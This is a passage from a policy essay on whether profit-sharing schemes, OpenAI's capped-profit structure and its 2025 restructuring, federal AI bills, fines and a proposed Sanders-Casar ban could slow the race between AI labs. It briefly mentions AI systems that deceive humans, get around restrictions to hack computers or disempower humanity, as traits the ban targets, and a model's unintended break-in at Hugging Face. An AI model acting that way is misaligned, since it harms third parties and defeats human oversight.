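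An ordinary tax on profits may do nothing to slow a race, even at a high rate. If it takes the same share from the winner and the runner-up, and both can deduct the costs of racing, then it reduces the gain and the cost by the same proportion, so a lab that raced before the tax would still race.

The designers' main argument for signing early is that it costs so little. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation had a present cost of about $650 million. The low cost is a good reason to sign while huge profits are remote, but it is too small to make the firm more careful in the meantime. As those profits get closer, the obligation grows, but so does the profit the firm is racing for. The clause's effect on the race therefore depends on the share of profit it takes, which in the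 2020 schedule is tiny until profits run into the trillions.

The expected cost of signing a windfall clause is also rising. O'Keefe and his co-authors warned that a firm with a clear prospect of windfall profits would be less willing to commit to giving them away, and by 2026 Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. No frontier lab has announced signing a windfall clause.

### Whether shared winnings calm rivals

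The designers have a better reply, that labs race partly because they fear a rival's victory. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, and the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

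The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes less care when the race is close or enmity is high.

If the winner has to give away a share *t* of the prize, its victory is less threatening to the others. Enmity falls to

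*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t·d*)

where *d* measures, on the same scale, how much the firms dislike seeing the money go to the causes named in the clause. The table uses a capability gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a value of 0.4 for *d*.

| Share given away | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| 0.76%, as for the firm earning $500 billion | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% |
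| 71% | 100% | 0% |

The leader gains by signing even at 71%. It keeps much less of the prize but no longer runs a 60% risk of losing everything. Bova and colleagues also found that firms had more reason to join as the race became more dangerous.

In the model, the distribution problem also affects safety. If the firms thought the donations no better than a disaster, *d* would be 1, enmity would not change and sharing would have no effect. Sharing helps somewhat as long as the firms prefer the donations to a disaster, and the more they like the causes, the smaller the share needed to make the winner fully safe.

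These results support a far stronger clause than the one proposed in 2020, whose average rate never reaches 50%. They also depend on every competitor signing, so Bova and his co-authors suggest that the clause take effect only once all have signed. This version of the model assumes that firms know one another's capabilities and choose their safety level once, and it leaves out the possibility that a winner might refuse to pay. The argument that a large enough shared prize could calm a race is reasonable, but nobody has tried it on real firms.

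### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but found that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit would control (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch calculated that for someone who invested $10 million, the cap would make no difference until the investment had returned $1 billion. On a $5 billion return, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

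Whether such a cap weakens an investor's interest in winning depends on how much the runner-up earns. The following example uses invented returns on the same $10 million stake.

| Size of the AI market | Return if OpenAI comes second | Return if it comes first | Gain from coming first, uncapped | Gain with the 100-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $200 million | $800 million | $600 million | $600 million |
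| Enormous | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | None |

The cap has no effect in the large market, but in the enormous one it removes the investor's financial reason to care who wins, because second place already pays the full $1 billion. A five-fold cap would remove that reason in both markets, since the investor would get $50 million for either first or second place.

OpenAI's later caps may have been about that low. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, says OpenAI negotiated the cap with each later investor, and quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that it was in "single digits now". On paper, capped profit answered the profit-motive objection much better than the windfall clause did. It applied to employees' shares as well as investors', and a low cap would take effect long before profits reached 1% of the world economy.

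However, the nonprofit that controlled the company owned everything above the caps, so it would gain from winning the race even if the investors did not. The caps also did not address the wish to be first for its own sake, and OpenAI could change them. Its 2019 announcement said it might "update our implementation as the world changes". In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

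### The October 2025 restructuring

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would remove the caps. According to The Information, OpenAI argued that switching investors to ordinary shares would satisfy a commitment to backers such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Removing the caps also made it possible again to sell shares to the public. The company completed the change on 28 October.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, which Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft got 27%, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025), and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's value reaches a certain level. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the company had not disclosed how many shares the warrant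 covered.

The nonprofit exchanged its claim on all returns above the caps for a fixed share of total returns. The table compares the two and assumes that the capped investors and employees could have taken a total of $1 trillion before reaching their limits. The real total is not public, and the table leaves out the warrant.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
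|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is very successful, but far worse if its success is extreme, which is the case OpenAI designed the caps for. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, as Transformer reported.

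Altman said the caps made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong companies. If he is right that no company will dominate, the caps would rarely have taken effect and the public has lost little. But then investors would also have had little to gain from removing them. Some may just have wanted ordinary shares they could sell on a stock market, but investors' insistence on removing the caps still suggests that they thought very large returns were possible.

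The restructuring ended whatever restraint the caps had placed on investors' desire to win, but it added some legal checks. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI agree that its directors would ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, and that a committee of the nonprofit could halt a release. These checks could matter more in a race than any division of profits, but the nonprofit and the company have the same board members, with one exception. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its change of mission and lost, according to a video caption in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein 2026).

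### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI addressed racing directly in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI, and to help it instead. The charter's example of a typical trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 the company added that it would merge with such a project even if its investors got nothing.

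This would reduce the pressure on both labs at the most dangerous moment. OpenAI would have no reason to cut safety work to catch up, and the leader would have one fewer rival. But OpenAI would judge whether the other project was close enough and careful enough, and the more money it had raised, the more it would lose by saying yes. Two nearly level labs could each decide that the other had not met the condition.

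OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the charter's condition for stepping aside. In April 2026 it published new principles that no longer mention stepping aside and that describe OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it used to be (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. Its charter expressed concern about a race that left no time for safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They now propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Like Anthropic after it dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI has moved from accepting a sacrifice it might have to make alone to proposing rules that would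 cover everyone.

### Who controls a promise to share

Many on the left distrust private giving as a substitute for public power, and the windfall clause gives them reason to. O'Keefe and his co-authors say the clause could appeal to firms partly because it could reduce the risk of hostile regulation, and because governments may be less likely to heavily tax or expropriate a company that has promised to share. A socialist could fairly describe this as a way for firms to insure themselves against democratic control. OpenAI also helped pay for the research.

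The designers reply that the clause could not stop a government from taxing the windfall. They would let a well-designed global tax replace it, and they concede that distribution by democratic institutions is often more legitimate. But they doubted that such a tax was politically possible in the near term. A national tax would also mostly benefit the country where the winning firm is based, while the clause could send money to people whose governments have no power to tax that firm. By their own account, the clause is a fallback, and they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt it.

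Donor control is the more practical complaint. Since 2024 Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, had urged California's attorney general to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a foundation independent of the company. According to The Fletcher School, the attorney general settled for conditions, which he said would ensure OpenAI used the assets for their intended purpose. Under the deal, people who also run the company's board decide how the Foundation spends its money. They began with a $25 billion commitment to health and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the dangers of AI. Both causes are worthwhile, but resilience work also helps OpenAI sell its products, and nobody outside the organisation voted on the choice.

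By the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of its holdings. It had owned the shares for only two months, so 2026 will be a fairer test of its giving. But nearly all its wealth is still in OpenAI, so it will have more to give away if OpenAI wins.

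The history of the caps also supports the charge that companies can revoke such promises. The designers of the windfall clause relied on contract law to prevent this, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to the profits above the caps, and its board gave them up. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest giving firms influence over the distributor as one way to persuade them to sign, but a windfall clause would be no safer than the caps if the firm had that influence.

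Bova and his co-authors found that a firm in the lead would usually prefer an existing clause to none, which makes outright withdrawal less likely. But they found that it would want to weaken a strong clause once it knew it was ahead, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. An independent distributor that could sue, but could not renegotiate without a court's approval, would be a better safeguard than the signatories' goodwill. Even this might fail against a company with trillions of dollars. O'Keefe and his co-authors worried that such a firm could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, and suggested giving distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

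### Taxes, public stakes and public ownership

Under public alternatives, companies would no longer decide whether to share. In 2025 and 2026, people with very different politics, including some executives, argued for such alternatives.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a tax that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. If the labs' revenue were twice their profit, the winner in the earlier example would pay $30 billion a year, about eight times what it would owe under the windfall clause, and the payments would start immediately. The tax would be a good way to raise money, but it would do little to slow a race because the runner-up would also pay 3%, and the gain from racing would fall only from $90 billion to about $85 billion.

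In October 2025 Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. The tax would make AI less attractive to the labs' customers and so somewhat reduce what every lab could gain from the race. It is mainly a remedy for lost wages. A windfall clause would not begin to replace those wages until one firm had become richer than any in history.

Public equity stakes would give the state a share of the profits without a new tax. When the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 in return for federal grants, Sanders supported the deal, arguing that taxpayers deserved a return on their money. The same argument could apply to AI labs that depend on public research or contracts. But a non-voting stake would not reduce the incentive to race, because the other shareholders would still want the company to win.

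A wealth fund with votes in several labs could do more. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. If a public fund owned 30% of both labs in the example, it would receive 30% of their combined $550 billion whichever lab won. It would gain nothing from a race and would bear 30% of the costs, so it would have a strong reason to vote for pacing.

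The cartel objection applies here too, because an owner of competing firms also profits when those firms raise prices. O’Keefe and colleagues considered such a fund, which would give every citizen votes and dividends, and expected it to attract antitrust scrutiny. They also thought it would be extremely expensive, and that company boards would block it with "poison pills", defences that commonly stop a buyer from acquiring more than 10–15% of the shares.

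Socialists want control as well as income. In *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (Jacobin, 2026), Nuno Teles argues that employers will use AI to make work less skilled and hold down pay, and that workers should fight to bring AI under public control. Neither a windfall clause nor a wealth fund would change how a manager uses AI in a warehouse or an office. O'Keefe and his co-authors admitted that they had largely avoided the question Teles raises about who should control advanced AI.

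Public ownership is the only one of these remedies that would eliminate private shareholders' gain from racing. A government that owned every lab in the country could also set a single pace for them without an agreement between rivals. It would still have foreign competitors, and it might not want to slow down. In 2026 the owner would have been the Trump administration, which had set up a task force to keep America in the lead on superintelligence.

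## Federal bills that would make coordination compulsory

A government can set the labs' pace without owning them by passing a law that binds them all at once. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would partly do this, though none had become law. Wright (2026) reports in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, thought the labs were using fears of extinction to justify "the creation of a cartel of billionaire AI companies". Safety advocates see a law as the best answer to this objection, because rivals need no private deal if a public body sets the limit.

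A law also applies to labs that would never volunteer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the labs a promising idea, but argued that requiring them at every company would take legislation.

### How a law changes the antitrust position

A joint pause may be automatically illegal, but labs that each obey the same statute have not agreed to anything.

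Labs might still face antitrust lawsuits over what they do together while complying, for example if a regulator asked them to design common tests. Courts look at how closely the government supervises the conduct. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of colluding when they sold newly listed shares. The Supreme Court threw out the antitrust claims, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the banks' conduct and was using it. So an AI regulator that actively used its authority would protect the labs better than one that rarely did.

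Informal encouragement from officials gives no such protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that approval without authority from Congress would not have protected them. Informal approval from Trump's Super Intelligence Force would therefore not make a joint slowdown legal, but an order under a suitable statute would.

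Labs may lobby together for such a statute under the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr*. Railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt their competitors, the truckers, and the Court allowed it because governments need to hear what people want and the Constitution protects the right to petition. But labs cannot start slowing down together while they wait for Congress to set a limit.

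The protection for lobbying does not cover lobbying of private bodies that set standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 recruits, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many states adopted that code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to treat the vote-packing as protected lobbying. Two of the three AI bills rely on private organisations to check models, so labs that jointly pressed those organisations to adopt a test a challenger would fail could be liable.

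### What the three bills would do

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they leave to the labs.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
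| Latest step | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Draft text released on 2 December |
| Who checks models | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| What they can block | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Any advanced model without approval | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
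| Limits on pace | No | No | Yes |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab could go ahead unless the government justified stopping it. The version introduced in July defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a private verifier found an imminent risk of such a catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, or for 90 days after a full written finding. This power goes further than Anthropic's June plan, which would not have let an agency stop training.

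The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a fairly dangerous model could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. The developer would probably supply most of the evidence on both sides. It would also hire the verifier, as Enron hired its auditor, Arthur Andersen. To guard against this, the bill would have a Commerce official license the verifiers and Congress's audit office report each year on their independence.

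FRONTIER handles the entrenchment objection better. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would have to hire a verifier. A start-up that earned $100 million a year and spent $1 billion on research would need a published safety framework and an annual audit, but no verifier. These tiered requirements would reduce the sudden jump in costs that a single threshold creates.

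The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by requiring a lab to wait for approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls that practice a "de facto" licensing system. A statute would at least let challengers read the rules, which the administration has kept secret.

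The SAFE AI Act draft is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before labs used them internally and before release, so a lab could not use an untested model to build the next one. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to "specify" and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use its powers to ban fully automated AI research. But if companies specify the bounds themselves, the bounds may do little to slow them unless CAISI can reject lax ones.

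CAISI would also need enough staff. The policy analyst Fatima Faisal Khan wrote of OpenAI's blueprint that a testing requirement binds only as far as the agency has the capacity to enforce it. She added that with about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors. Her argument supports SAFE's design over the other two, provided Congress funds it.

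The July version of FRONTIER set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order, and made wilful defiance a crime. SAFE's sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Their draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

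SAFE's main weakness is timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. METR's staff thought AI progress at Anthropic had probably doubled in speed. If that is true across the labs, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write its main rules.

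Left critics and safety advocates both objected that the earlier House proposals would override state laws. Gizmodo reported that J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called FRONTIER's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, a "disastrous proposal" that Big Tech was celebrating. He objected that it would replace state protections with federal safeguards that did not yet exist, and that it ignored harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but worse than nothing because it would override state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have blocked new state rules on auditing and incident reports. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws.

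SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who praised it for leaving room for states. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised one. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any of these bills.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it among lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. A spokesperson told AFP that the bill would require developers to test the most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

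Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could forestall stronger laws later. He concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The AI Now Institute had made the same complaint about Amodei's earlier proposal, but Hashim made it as someone who wants strong rules against catastrophic risk.

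In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law to limit the speed of frontier development, which would turn his September appeal to rival labs into a legal duty. Critics thought this was too weak as well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), published on 1 December, reports warnings from AI safety experts that his law would still allow dangerous progress. Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Bernie Sanders, replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

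The critics are right that a speed limit only delays the point at which labs reach a dangerous level. If superintelligence is two years away at full speed, halving the speed makes it four. Whether that helps depends on what people do with the extra two years. The limit would be enough if safety researchers needed three years to solve the problem, but if they needed ten, a regulator would also need the legal power to tighten the limit to zero. SAFE's emergency power and growth limits could work together in roughly this way, although an emergency order is a poor tool for a halt that might last years.

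### How large a fine has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma between labs A and B, each lab gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does. A fine removes this incentive if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 4.

Suppose the law sets it at 5. A lab that races then expects to lose 2.5, which gives these payoffs:

| | B paces | B races |
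|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3.5 |
| A races | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each lab now does better by pacing whatever it expects its rival to do, so the two need neither trust nor a secret understanding.

The required fine depends heavily on the detection rate. It would have to exceed 20 if inspectors caught only one violation in ten, but only about 2.2 if evaluators inside the labs caught nine in ten. Evaluators and penalties therefore work best together, but the labs' voluntary schemes have only evaluators.

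The fines in the July version of FRONTIER look small by this test. In the earlier example of two labs competing for a $500 billion prize, racing was worth $90 billion a year and cost $30 billion, a net gain of $60 billion, or about $15 billion over 90 days. A lab that defied an emergency order for all 90 days would face a fine of up to $900 million, around 6% of its gain. Several violations at once would raise the total, but the threat of prison for executives is probably a stronger deterrent. FRONTIER would do little to slow a lab that filed its reports and received no emergency order, because fast development would not in itself break the law. SAFE could penalise racing itself, once CAISI had set a limit.

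The payoffs may also explain why labs might support regulation in general but resist it in detail. A law that binds both labs gives each 4 instead of 2, so both should want it. But a lab that found a loophole only it could use would get 6. This fits Anthropic's record of calling for strong rules and drafting weak ones, although a company that simply preferred weak rules would behave the same way.

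### Whether rules are needed whoever owns the labs

Some safety advocates, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger does not depend on who owns a lab. They called for an international ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a government or a charity would need binding limits as much as a company does.

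The socialists Nick Couldry and Wittekindt see the problem as who owns AI and who profits from it, which a safety rule would not change. The World Socialist Web Site's writers distrust the American state itself, so they would probably not accept Commerce Department rules as a substitute for changing who is in charge.

The two-lab example can show what each side has to assume. Suppose that 1.5 of the gain of 2 from racing is profit, and the remaining 0.5 is national security or prestige. If nobody can profit from racing, each lab still gains 0.5 by doing it, so the race continues. But the fine needed to stop it is much smaller:

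| | Gain from racing | Fine must exceed, at 50% detection | Fine must exceed, at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| With profit | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Without profit | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

These numbers support both the safety advocates' claim that removing profit is not enough and the socialists' claim that profit accounts for most of the problem. A fine of just over 1 would also be easier to get through Congress than one of just over 4, partly because the labs would have less money at stake in defeating it.

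The safety advocates' conclusion depends on the 0.5, the value a lab places on being ahead apart from profit. If profit were the only reason to race, removing it would end the race without any fine. The Soviet Union's weapons programmes are good evidence that other motives exist, but they do not show how strong those motives would be in AI labs without shareholders. Public ownership could also strengthen those motives. If a state that took over a lab valued being ahead at 2 instead of 0.5, the race would be as hard to stop as before.

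Separate ownership of A and B also matters. A single owner would care about the labs' combined payoff, which is 8 if both pace, 6 if one races and 4 if both race, so it would pace both without a law. The claim that rules are needed under any form of ownership therefore fails for a single public owner with no rivals. No government is in that position, because labs in other countries would still compete. An American fine could not reach those labs either, so foreign competition limits both public ownership and fines.

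A publicly owned lab is also hard to fine. Ohio tried to penalise the US Department of Energy for pollution at its uranium plant at Fernald, but in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the department was immune from fines for past violations of two environmental laws. Congress removed the immunity for hazardous waste later that year. A government that nationalised the labs would have to remove its immunity in a similar way, and have someone other than the officials running the labs enforce the rules. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because the two jobs conflicted.

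### The industry codes of 1933

The example includes a fine without explanation, but companies can influence the political process that sets real penalties. Left critics therefore argue that a public limit may be public in name only. The United States tried something similar during the Depression.

Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933 in response to a race to the bottom. Firms were cutting wages and prices to survive, and few dared to stop alone. The act let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. Once President Roosevelt approved a code, it had the force of law, and firms that followed it were exempt from the antitrust laws. More than 500 industries adopted codes.

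The first code, for cotton textiles, ended child labour in the mills and set minimum wages. It also restricted output by limiting how many hours a week mills could run their machines, and the industry's own trade association largely ran the body that administered it. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large firms were using codes to dominate small ones. Darrow and a colleague added that the country had to choose between government-backed monopoly and a planned economy under social ownership. Socialists make a similar argument about AI today. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935, partly because Congress had handed over lawmaking power without setting a clear standard.

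The 2026 bills avoid the worst features of the codes, since none lets the labs draft joint rules and then exempts them from antitrust law. FRONTIER comes closest, because each large developer would write its own safety framework, and the bill's July version told developers to draw on widely accepted industry practice. Officials would still set minimum requirements. Under SAFE the government would set the safety standards, but it would depend on the few companies that build the models for much of the information it needs. The Commerce Department also exists largely to promote American business, so the new regulator could face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission.

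Later events support the safety advocates. In 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which restored the codes' protections for workers (a minimum wage, limits on working hours and restrictions on child labour) but not the trade associations' codes or the limits on output that had protected firms. An AI law could make the same separation, though Congress managed it only after five years and a failed experiment.

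### Lina Khan's case for existing law

Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, thinks the argument over new bills distracts from powers the government already has. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, she called on the authorities to use those powers. She wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

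She also argued that racing itself might be illegal. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition", and she suggested that these include dangerous behaviour by a company that knows it may force rivals to do the same. Her precedent was *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934). Keppel sold penny sweets to children and hid a coin in a few of the wrappers, making each purchase a small gamble. Other sweet makers thought this wrong but lost sales if they refused to copy it. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order to stop, condemning competition that makes rivals lose business "unless they will descend to a practice" they feel morally bound to avoid.

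In the payoff table, that burden is the 0 that a lab gets by pacing while its rival races. *Keppel* therefore addresses the race more directly than most of the bills do, and it needs no agreement between the labs. It could also coexist with the cartel lawsuit, because the law could forbid labs to agree on a slower pace and still hold each lab liable for racing recklessly. A public enforcer would then decide when hard competition becomes dangerous.

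The precedent is limited because judges already regarded luring children into gambling as contrary to public policy, whereas no settled standard defines how fast is too fast for an AI lab. In the 1980s courts also became less willing to let the FTC condemn conduct that broke no other law. The penalties are also weak, because when the FTC proves an unfair method of competition, it usually gets an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company disobeys. In 2025 those fines were just over $50,000 per violation. A first offence would therefore cost a lab almost nothing beyond its legal fees, far less than it would gain from racing.

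State laws can carry larger penalties. California can seek up to $2,500 for each unfair business practice, which adds up to a large sum if a court counts each customer as a separate violation. Personal charges against executives, which Lina Khan also has in mind, might deter more than financial penalties because the people who choose to race would be punished themselves.

The strongest practical argument for her approach is that it could begin immediately, while most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. But existing law depends on enforcers willing to use it, and she doubts that the current FTC is independent of Trump. State attorneys general, who do not answer to him, could bring cases under state law while Congress debates the bills. A successful case would give lawmakers a working definition of reckless development to write into a statute.

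## The Sanders-Casar ban and left support for a pause

Lina Khan wants enforcers to punish reckless racing under existing law, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which the labs are racing to build, and halt work on advanced AI until a new government department had written safety rules. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House.

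### What the Act would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is unusually broad because it includes AI that merely equals human ability. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

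A further ban applies to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe them, they include the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
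- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The ban covers use inside a company, and its funding provision applies to investors, whom many socialists blame for the pressure to race.

The pause on other advanced systems would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders's office also lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or barring it from doing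 business. These penalties are much harder to absorb than the fines in the other federal bills.

The entrenchment objection applies to this bill too. A large company could use income from its existing products to survive a long pause, while a start-up with nothing on the market might run out of money. Afterwards, both would need the department's approval, which the large company could more easily afford to seek.

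### Whether it would outlaw today's models

In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen argues that the precursor ban would criminalise AI that people already use. His best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both traits that the bill lists. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

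Schlangen is right about the wording. The item on deception is even broader, since a poker program that bluffs arguably deceives humans. Because the ban covers possession, people who had downloaded a capable open model to their own computers could be violating it.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sanders objected to letting companies make their products "even more advanced", which suggests he wants to keep AI near its current level rather than take chatbots off the market. Neither remark explains why the precursor ban would not cover a leading model already on sale.

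Someone could defend the current text by arguing that a model that hacks into other companies should be illegal. That position is coherent but more drastic than the one the sponsors have argued for in public. If they only want to stop further progress, they could limit the list to models more capable than those on sale when the law passes, or tell the department to set a measurable threshold for each trait.

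Thresholds would also make the ban easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeded a fixed amount of computation, but deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence requires a prediction. A developer may also discover a trait only after training the model. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would usually have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The labs' published warnings would help prosecutors show this, which might make the labs less candid.

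In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research. Schlangen thinks people could debate whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A narrow bill would need to define the term with a numerical threshold.

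The Act had not become law by early December, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some lab employees endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Other safety advocates were more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

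### How Sanders arrived at a ban

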